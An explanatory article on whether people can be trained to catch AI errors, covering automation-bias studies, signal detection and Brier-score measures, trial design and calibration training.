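# Can people be trained to detect AI errors, and does the skill last?

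## What AI errors are and how often people miss them

An AI error is an answer, recommendation or action by an artificial intelligence system that is wrong by a standard independent of the system. For example, a chatbot may give a drug dose that contradicts the drug's label, or a grading program may give a low mark to an essay that is good according to the marking key. Many such errors come from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models sometimes generate plausible statements with no basis in fact, which researchers call hallucinations.

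Catching an error is a different task from recognising AI-made text or images, because a paragraph written by a machine may still be entirely right. Labelling rules deal with origin. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes Article 50 of the EU's AI Act as requiring that users know about the AI and can identify AI-generated content. Someone who asks a chatbot a question already knows that the answer comes from AI, but still has to decide whether to believe it.

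That decision usually falls to the user. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers for Microsoft, noted that calls for human oversight make users the last line of defence against AI failures. Training is an obvious way to try to improve their decisions. Psychologists have long tried to train judgement in other settings, and some researchers now test training people to judge AI advice.

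### Four possible outcomes

An AI answer is right or wrong, and the person who meets it accepts it or rejects it.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI answer is right** | Useful help | False alarm (underreliance) |
| **The AI answer is wrong** | Missed error (overreliance) | Caught error |

Overreliance means accepting AI answers that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI answers that are right. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that a person rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right answers that the person rejects. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a user rejects 4 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. The catch rate is 40% and the false alarm rate is only 10%, yet 9 of the 13 rejected answers were right.

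The two rates have to be read together, because a user who rejects everything catches every error. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because gains on right answers can hide losses on wrong ones. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which people had AI help with checking AI answers. Their overall scores barely changed, but their catch rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Catching an error is also a separate result from ending up with the right answer, because a person may replace one wrong answer with another.

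### How often people miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard contrary information, is older than chatbots. Researchers first described it in aviation, and others later documented it in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. In a well-known medical study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced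 readers.

These large drops do not carry over directly to a hospital. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far above the rate of systems in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings. The drops also reflect both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, because the experiment compared the two with each other. An AI error can be a missing alert as well as a false statement, and a smaller experiment in the same review compared readers' response to missing alerts with unaided reading. Ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI.

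Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran a much larger comparison with a chatbot. They gave 359 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right answer that takes some working out. In the best-known item of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the study, 121 people worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot followed hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way.

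People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Those two averages include the nearly half of trials in which people never opened the chat. When they did open it, they rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart but still accepted about four in five wrong answers. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong.

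The puzzles probably make the catch rate look worse than it would on easier material. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the intuitive one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many participants had no better answer to compare it with. Following the chatbot was also reasonable. If the gain from its right answers and the loss from its wrong ones stayed as measured, an assistant that was right only a little over a third of the time would raise the average score. Shaw and Nave, who call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", accept that deferring to a better system can be the best policy.

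Their third experiment, with 450 people, bears more directly on training. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers, against 20.0% in the comparison group, and fewer of the right ones, 7.8% against 12.4%. Greater suspicion alone would not produce that pattern. But the same participants also did much better on a puzzle without any AI (64.2% against 42.4%), so much of the improvement may have come from thinking harder about the puzzles. These participants received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

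Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let people decline to answer, an option most experiments leave out. Across five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask the AI. Where no money was at stake, AI access cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments, so some people gave up answers they would have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, it was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

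Payments and reminders helped a little. When a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents and a reminder appeared at every question, people with AI access declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People with the same payments and no AI declined 41% of the time. The experiments don't give a useful false alarm rate, because the AI gave almost no right answers to reject and a participant who distrusted everything would have looked ideal. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether AI access reduces "I don't know" answers as much when the AI is usually right. They also found that stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so the results concern how people respond to wrong answers and don't estimate how often current systems give them.

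Many people in the puzzles and the film quiz did not know the right answer, but the teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) had it in front of them. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list that marked each of five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had set the grade, and the rest read that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

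When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade under the colleague label and 1.59 points under the AI label. Adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and characteristics such as gender, age, education and experience raised the difference to 0.30 points, the basis for the paper's headline figure of a 22% larger gap. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference. The AI label therefore made an existing problem modestly worse. The proposed grade was three points off, and even teachers who thought a colleague had set it ended nearly half that distance from the fair grade, which they could have read off the list. The label's effect was clear among younger teachers and those who rated themselves as good with technology, and small among the others. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between groups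 are uncertain, but being comfortable with technology did not visibly protect teachers from the effect.

People also make poor use of good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. The doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions.

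### Why people miss errors

Blanchard and colleagues note that a language model's right and wrong answers can share the same fluency, confidence and coherence, so the wording does little to help a reader tell them apart. A conversational manner seems to make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University report, describes research in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was badly wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that fluency contributed to the film-quiz result, but their data fit equally well with plain trust in the AI, or with the convenience of having any answer at all.

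Many users also lack the independent knowledge to see the mistake. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), a study of students' own accounts, the errors students mentioned most were faulty citations and invented facts. Anyone can look those up, but noticing flawed reasoning takes knowledge of the subject. Students can't report mistakes they missed, so their accounts must understate how often the reasoning is flawed. Expertise does help. The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong, though they still got more than half of those images wrong.

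Checking takes effort, and people who use an AI to finish a task seldom want to slow down. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded 77 people working on three everyday tasks with a language model that had been set up to give plausible false information. Those who missed the errors tended to copy and paste, and to skip reading the task at the start. Some hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it anyway. These are correlations, and careless readers may differ from careful ones in other ways. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. The people who hesitated may have been sceptical but relied on the answer without verifying it.

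The effort needed to check an AI's answer depends on the answer's form. A radiologist can quickly inspect a region that the AI has flagged, but Sánchez argues that checking a fluently written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Effort doesn't fully explain why people miss errors, though. When Shaw and Nave gave people only 30 seconds per puzzle, those who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time did (72.3% against 74.6%).

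Then there is the effect of a good track record. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people make diagrams with an AI that erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and people who saw more errors used it less. An assistant that seldom errs gives its users little reason to hold back. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, puts the idea into a formula. A person who has been told that an assistant is right with probability *r*, and has then seen *n* answers of which *m* proved right, perceives its reliability as

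(*k* × *r* + *m*) / (*k* + *n*)

where *k* is the number of answers that the original statement is worth in that person's mind. Take someone told to expect one error in ten, who gives that statement the weight of ten answers. After 40 right answers in a row, perceived reliability is (9 + 40) / 50, or 98%, and the expected error rate has shrunk from one in ten to one in fifty. The model then assumes that people check less as perceived reliability rises. So far Trattner has explored it only in simulations, but it gives a plausible account of how a warning could wear off without anyone forgetting it.

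### What a training programme has to show

Training people to catch AI errors raises three questions. The first is whether it improves discrimination, meaning how well people separate wrong answers from right ones, or only makes them warier of every answer (in signal detection terms, whether it raises d-prime or only shifts the criterion). When errors are rare, extra wariness mostly leads people to reject right answers. Suppose an assistant is wrong once in 100 answers, and a course raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate by 20 points. In every 500 answers, people who took the course will catch one more error and reject about 99 more right answers.

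The second question is whether the skill transfers to tasks, kinds of error and AI models that were not in the training. Someone who has learned to look up citations may be no better at spotting a bad inference, and next year's model will probably make different mistakes from the one used in the course. The third question is whether the improvement lasts. A test on the day of the course is weak evidence of how the same person will treat a wrong answer six months later, after seeing several hundred right ones.

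## How to tell whether training has worked

A higher catch rate alone does not show that a course has worked, because people who have only become warier also catch more errors. In an invented example, an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Before training, a user rejects 8 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Two courses, A and B, change these figures as follows.

| | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions | D-prime | Criterion |
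|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 8 (40%) | 8 (10%) | 80 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| **After course A** | 12 (60%) | 18 (22.5%) | 74 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| **After course B** | 12 (60%) | 8 (10%) | 84 | 1.53 | 0.51 |

Both courses raise the catch rate from 40% to 60%, which is four more errors caught, but only course B improves discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. After course A, the user also rejects ten more right answers and so makes six fewer correct decisions than before, while course B leaves the number of right answers rejected unchanged.

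### D-prime and the criterion

The last two columns of the table come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of thing apart. In this theory, each AI answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the person reading it. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but some wrong answers look plausible and some right ones look odd, so the two sets overlap. The person rejects an answer when suspicion passes a threshold. D-prime is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong answers arouse and the average that right answers arouse, in standard deviations. The criterion describes where the threshold lies. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

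d-prime = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25, 40% becomes −0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. Before training, d-prime is −0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.03. Someone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often has a d-prime of zero, no matter how suspicious they are.

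A high criterion means that the user rejects an answer only when it seems very suspicious. Course A lowers the criterion from 0.77 to 0.25 and leaves d-prime almost unchanged. The criterion also falls after course B, to 0.51, although the user rejects no more right answers than before. This happens because the formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages, which moves when wrong answers start to look more suspicious. A change in the criterion is therefore hard to interpret without the two rates.

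If someone catches all five wrong answers in a short test, the catch rate is 100% and z is infinite. The usual fix, which Peh and colleagues also use, is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of answers, for both wrong and right answers. Five out of five then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Studies also differ in their labels. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting right advice as a "hit" and accepting wrong advice as a "false alarm", which gives the same d-prime but reverses the sign of the criterion.

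Greater wariness can still be worth having. Course A gained four caught errors at the price of ten extra false alarms, which is a good exchange if a missed error costs more than two and a half times as much as a false alarm. Peh and colleagues give the general rule. A person should reject an answer when its appearance is more typical of a wrong answer than of a right one by at least this factor:

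(share of right answers ÷ share of wrong answers) × (stakes when the answer is right ÷ stakes when it is wrong)

How readily a person should reject AI answers depends on how often the answers are wrong and on the stakes, meaning the benefit of a correct decision plus the harm of a mistaken one. If one answer in five is wrong and the stakes are the same for right and wrong answers, the person should reject an answer only when the signs they see are at least four times as likely in a wrong answer as in a right one. If the stakes are ten times higher for wrong answers, that threshold drops from 4 to 0.4, and the person should reject many answers that are probably right. An employer who only wants staff to be warier could try a simple instruction before paying for a course.

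The total number of correct decisions depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the test, so it is not a safe substitute for d-prime. Suppose 50 of the 100 answers had been wrong and the user's two rates, before and after course A, had been the same as in the original test. Correct decisions would have risen from 65 before the course to about 69 after it, and the course would have looked like a success instead of a failure.

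### Higher accuracy without better discrimination

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) shows the problem in real data. In this experiment, 240 people each judged whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable, with advice from a multi-modal AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. The advice was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall advice. A second group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, a third saw a written explanation, and a fourth saw the separate verdicts with an explanation for each. The experiment varied the display and didn't involve training, but a course would need the same analysis.

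| What people saw | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall advice only** | 44% | 32% | 61.8% | 0.30 |
| **With separate verdicts** | 36% | 28% | 63.1% | 0.24 |
| **With an explanation** | 40% | 28% | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| **With both** | 35% | 23% | 66.9% | 0.38 |

People made a larger share of correct decisions with the richer displays. Mishra and colleagues used this share to measure "appropriate reliance", and the effect of explanations on it passed their preregistered statistical test. But people who saw everything rejected less of both the right and the wrong advice. They became more accurate because they followed the AI more often, and it was right more often than they were.

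The d-prime values, calculated here from the published rates, rise by 0.08 from the first row to the last. That difference is small relative to its standard error of roughly 0.14, and the researchers found no sign in their own tests that the additions affected right and wrong advice differently. A study of this size could have missed a modest gain in discrimination. But even if d-prime had stayed at 0.30 while the false alarm rate fell to 23%, the share of correct decisions would have reached about 66%.

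Showing people the separate verdicts changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed with each other. On those listings, it raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut the share of wrong advice that people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but seeing it made people more likely to follow the advice.

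*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that people can do well with an accurate system merely by complying with it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose dividing a person's loss into discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases, and reliance loss, which comes from following it too often or too rarely. Participants answer alone, then see the AI's advice. For the cases where the two differ, the researchers calculate the best score a person could get by following the AI as often as the participant did, but in the best cases for it. The discrimination loss is the gap between that score and the participant's real score. The reliance loss is the gap between that score and the best score possible at any rate of following.

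Guo and colleagues also object to calling every accepted AI error overreliance. Someone who scores below the AI might do better by following it more often, even if most of their mistakes come from following it when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore define overreliance as following the AI more often than the best strategy would. Their method usefully counts serious mistakes more heavily than trivial ones, but it needs each participant's unaided answer. Mishra and colleagues did not collect those, so nobody can apply the method to the used-car study.

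People can also learn from training without improving their final score. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, revisited an earlier experiment that taught people descriptions of the exam questions a language model tended to get wrong. The training had not made people more accurate when they answered such questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues pointed out that someone may rightly distrust the model and still not know the answer. They taught the same descriptions to 20 people, but asked them only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating when the model would fail.

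The study gives good reason to measure rejection separately from the final answer, but only weak evidence that the training worked. It had no control group, used the same 20 questions before and after, and recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends. It also measured overall accuracy, which could have risen because participants generally used the AI more, or less, than before.

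### Scoring stated probabilities

Instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, a person can state how likely it is to be wrong. The Brier score grades such probabilities. Let *p* be the stated probability that an answer is wrong, and let *y* be 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Zero is a perfect score, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, notes two useful properties. People get the best expected score by stating what they really believe, so the score does not reward bluffing. It also splits into three parts:

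Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error, which Siegert and other forecasters call "reliability", is the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Resolution, the counterpart of discrimination, measures how far the person has sorted the answers into groups with different error rates. Uncertainty depends only on how often the AI is wrong, so the person can't change it.

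Suppose again that 20 of 100 answers are wrong. A user rates 20 of the answers as 70% likely to be wrong, and 12 of them are. The user rates the other 80 as 5% likely to be wrong, and 8 of them are. The actual error rates in the two groups are 60% and 10%, compared with 20% overall.

- Calibration error: [20 × (0.70 − 0.60)² + 80 × (0.05 − 0.10)²] ÷ 100 = 0.004
- Resolution: [20 × (0.60 − 0.20)² + 80 × (0.10 − 0.20)²] ÷ 100 = 0.040
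- Uncertainty: 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160
- Brier score: 0.004 − 0.040 + 0.160 = 0.124

A course can improve a user's Brier score without teaching the user to tell wrong answers from right ones. For example, a second user might give every answer a 50% chance of being wrong and score 0.25. If a course teaches this user only that the AI is wrong one time in five, the user can say 20% every time and score 0.16, a large improvement. The user's calibration is now perfect, but resolution is still zero because every answer gets the same estimate.

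Poor calibration can also cancel out good discrimination. Siegert describes a hypothetical forecaster who faces events with chances from 5% to 55% and states every chance correctly except the highest, which the forecaster calls a certainty. The forecaster knows a good deal about which events are likely, but the calibration error (0.034) is larger than the resolution (0.029), so the forecaster scores slightly worse than someone who gives the average chance of 30% every time.

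Small samples give less exact estimates of calibration error and resolution than of the total score. In Siegert's simulations with 250 forecasts each, the standard formulas overstated both components by about a tenth on average. Corrected formulas exist, and a trial should at least collect the same number of judgements from every group.

Researchers sometimes ask instead how confident people are in their own decisions, a question about metacognition. A course could lower everyone's confidence without making it a better guide to which decisions are right. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, measure average confidence separately from meta-d-prime. Meta-d-prime expresses how well confidence separates a person's correct decisions from their incorrect ones, in the same units as d-prime. Dividing meta-d-prime by d-prime adjusts for how good the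 person is at the task.

### Why self-ratings are a poor measure

Many evaluations ask people to rate their own skill instead of using any of these scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, cites a 2024 survey of 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of which relied on self-ratings. Verí also pooled three studies that gave the same people both a self-rating scale and a test with right and wrong answers. The correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156). At that level, self-ratings are almost useless for predicting test scores.

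The estimate comes from only three studies, all from one research programme, and the largest reported a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. But *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 288 teachers in Taiwan, also found only weak correlations, between 0.07 and 0.24, between teachers' self-ratings and their test results. Some groups of teachers rated themselves well above their test results and others well below.

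Most of these tests are multiple-choice questions about AI, so they don't directly measure whether people can catch errors. Peh and colleagues observe that knowing that models hallucinate is different from catching a hallucination in one's own work under time pressure. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of an AI literacy workshop, compared pupils' self-ratings with their actual use of a language model in a science task. The self-ratings predicted neither how pupils managed their use of the model nor how well they did. The workshop improved how they used the model but barely changed their self-ratings, so a questionnaire alone would have missed most of its effect. A course might also raise people's opinion of their skill without improving it.

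### Designing a sound trial

The first step is to collect AI answers that someone has checked without relying on the AI. In the used-car study, three independent experts judged each price without seeing the AI's advice. The set must contain both right and wrong answers. Peh and colleagues, who are developing a test of AI skills, also recommend including true statements that sound surprising. Without them, a person could do well by rejecting whatever looks odd.

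Natural errors are the most realistic material, but it can be hard to collect enough of them. When Peh and colleagues told a current model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused, so they used code to insert errors into the model's finished replies. They chose kinds of errors that are common in machine-written summaries, such as unsupported additions. When the model was given both a draft and its source, it corrected every planted error in all 15 runs. If participants can consult an AI during the test, their scores may therefore reflect the AI's ability to find errors rather than their own.

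Next, the researchers assign people at random to the training or to a control group, because volunteers for a course on AI errors probably differ from other people before it starts. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from company emissions reports, attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance, and people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. If sceptics are more likely to sign up, researchers who compare people who took the course with people who didn't will mistake an existing difference for an effect of the training.

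The control group should also do something comparable with its time. Several studies of *Bad News*, an online game meant to teach people to recognise fake news, compared its players with people who had played *Tetris*. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, object that the two games differ in many ways, including whether players see any misinformation. They would prefer a control group that sees the same material in the same game format, without the instruction in spotting fakes. For a course on AI errors, the control group might spend the same amount of time reading the same AI answers and rating how clearly they are written.

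Both groups then take the same test in the same format. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* flagged fewer errors when they also had to type in the correct value, so small differences in format can matter. If the trained group only ticked a box while the control group wrote out corrections, the trained group would flag more errors even if the training did nothing.

If participants are tested both before and after the course, the two tests should use different answers, and half the participants should take them in the opposite order. Otherwise, an apparent improvement may only mean that the second set was easier. Seabrooke and colleagues suspected this had happened in an earlier Indian study of *Bad News*, in which all 1,002 participants saw the same headlines first and the same ones second. That study was one of the few to find a clear gain in discrimination (0.45 standard deviations). They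 gave the game to 150 Indian participants, swapped the sets for about half of them, and found no improvement. But the order can't be the whole explanation, because the participants who saw the original order did not improve either. The headlines were also older by then, and the new study was too small to detect a very small gain.

Both studies used only two true and six false headlines in each test, so one changed judgement about a true headline moves a participant's score on the true headlines by 50 percentage points. The choice of items can also create an apparent benefit. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the false items look believable at first and the true ones look doubtful, a general rise in suspicion can look like better judgement. A long and varied set of items reduces both problems.

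Researchers should test people straight after the course and again weeks or months later, with new items and no refresher in between. Some items in each test should come from a task and an AI model that the training didn't include. Each test should also include a long run of mostly right answers, because errors may be much rarer in daily use than in the course. Naming one main outcome in advance, such as d-prime on new items at the later test, helps because a trial with a dozen outcomes can easily produce one good result by chance.

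### How many people, and what to do about dropouts

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that the trial should be able to find. Suppose that effect is 0.26 standard deviations, a figure taken from research on training people to avoid reasoning biases. It would put the average trained person ahead of about 60% of the control group. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power), the number needed in each of two equal groups is

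2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.26² ≈ 232

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the z values for the significance level and the power. If 30% of people will drop out before the last test, the trial has to start with 232 ÷ 0.70, or about 332 people in each group. Halving the effect to 0.13 would quadruple the number needed to about 930 per group, before allowing for dropouts. By the same formula, the 60 people per condition in the used-car study were enough to detect a difference of about 0.5 between two conditions.

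The required sample size also depends on the trial's design. Testing people before the course can reduce it, because researchers can then adjust for how good each person already was. If scores on the first and last tests correlate at 0.5, the requirement falls by a quarter, to 174 per group. Assigning whole classes instead of individuals raises it, because classmates share a teacher and influence one another. If each class has 20 people and differences between classes account for 5% of the variation in scores, the trial needs nearly twice as many people.

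Recruiting extra people makes up for dropouts but doesn't prevent bias. If mainly the people who found the course difficult leave, the trained group will look better at the later test because its weakest members have gone. A trial report should give the number who left each group and their scores on the first test. It should compare everyone by the group they were assigned to, including people who never finished the course, and show how the result changes under a pessimistic assumption about the missing scores. For example, if the 30% who left the trained group gained nothing, an effect of 0.26 among those who stayed shrinks to 0.18 for everyone assigned to the course.

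## Training people to match confidence to accuracy

In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, access to a chatbot made people surer of their answers, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Calibration training tries to correct this kind of misplaced confidence. People are well calibrated if, for example, they are right about 80% of the time when they are 80% sure. In most of the research, which predates chatbots, people rate how sure they are of their own quiz answers or forecasts. They could do the same exercise with an AI's answers.

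### A calibration session, step by step

The trainee answers a question and states how likely the answer is to be right. On a true-or-false question, 50% means a pure guess and 100% means certainty. The trainee then sees the correct answer. After a batch of questions, the trainee gets a summary that compares stated confidence with results, and uses it to adjust their confidence ratings in the next batch. A summary of 100 questions might look like this (the figures are invented).

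| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| **80%** | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| **100%** | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| **Average: 80%** | 100 | 68 | 68% |

This trainee is overconfident by 12 points overall. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a simple remedy for a pattern like the one in the second row, which is to say 65% whenever one would previously have said 80%. If the trainee does this, and also says 80% instead of 100%, stated confidence will match accuracy at every level, provided the next questions are equally hard. The calibration error in the Brier score falls from 0.021 to zero. Resolution stays at 0.007, because the trainee has changed the confidence stated for each group of answers without moving any answer to a different group. The trainee still gets 32 questions wrong and is no better at telling which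 ones.

The session includes both outcome feedback, where people learn the correct answer after a judgement, and performance feedback, where they see a summary of their accuracy or calibration over many judgements. A single outcome reveals little about calibration, because a well-calibrated person who is 80% sure will still be wrong one time in five.

### Early experiments on feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After each session, the trainees received their calibration graphs and scores and discussed them for five to ten minutes. Their calibration improved greatly, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A version with three sessions produced the same pattern. Discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, did not improve.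 Such quick learning looks more like an adjustment to the numbers people report than a skill that grows with practice. The better calibration carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The two experiments trained only 24 people in total.

*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared different kinds of feedback. Participants forecast 55 football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Those who learned only the results barely improved. Those given feedback on their calibration improved in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Those given feedback on their resolution did about as poorly as those who learned only the results, probably because a forecaster can't learn from a low resolution score which signs to look for in the next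 game.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared performance feedback with teaching about the task itself, which they call environmental feedback. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, 29 students received a personal calibration graph and a few minutes of advice, 30 heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and 25 only did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. The table gives the averages before and after, using the resolution part of the Brier score to measure discrimination.

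| | Calibration graph | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard slides: right answers** | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| **Hard slides: overconfidence (points)** | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| **Hard slides: discrimination** | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| **Easy slides: right answers** | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| **Easy slides: overconfidence (points)** | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
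| **Easy slides: discrimination** | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

On the hard slides, the calibration graph reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination, while the lecture improved discrimination but left overconfidence unchanged. On the easy slides, the lecture increased overconfidence. Average confidence, calculated from the published figures, rose from 78% to 92%, while accuracy rose only from 74% to 81%. The lecture group's gain in discrimination on the easy slides was not clearly larger than the untrained group's.

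Both trained groups could consult their notes during the second test, which was held the same day, so the experiment measured immediate effects under favourable conditions. It suggests that teaching people about a subject, or about an AI's typical faults, may help them tell right answers from wrong ones but also make them overconfident. Courses that teach either probably need calibration feedback as well.

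### Why weather forecasters are well calibrated

Weather forecasters are a standard example of good calibration. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, mention them alongside racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, and note that all three get prompt feedback on their judgements. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, then makes another such forecast. Over the years, the forecaster can learn how often it rains after a 70% forecast. Outcome feedback did little for Benson and Önkal's participants, but they had only a few sessions to notice any pattern.

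Feedback may not be the whole explanation, because weather forecasters also have good data and a task that changes little from day to day. But few AI users get similar feedback. Someone who accepts a false date from a chatbot may never find out, and will then remember the answer as correct. Intelligence analysts also seldom get quick feedback, according to Kelly and Mandel, so one might expect training to help them.

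### A calibration course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial course from Hubbard Decision Research on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts with an average of five years' experience. The online course takes three to four hours and includes six calibration tests, with both outcome and performance feedback. Each test mixes true-or-false statements with questions that call for a range, such as when Shakespeare was born. Trainees should be 90% sure that each range contains the right figure, so about 18 out of 20 ranges should contain it.

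The course teaches two techniques for arriving at a number. In the equivalent bet test, trainees imagine they can win $1,000 either by betting that their answer is right or by spinning a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. Trainees who would rather spin the wheel should lower their stated confidence, and those who would rather bet on their answer should raise it. In a premortem, trainees assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and revise the answer.

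Trainees also learn that they are not yet calibrated if their expected and actual scores on 20 true-or-false questions differ by more than two. This rule is strict for such a short test. A perfectly calibrated person who was 80% sure of every answer would fail it by chance about one time in six, and might then adjust their confidence unnecessarily.

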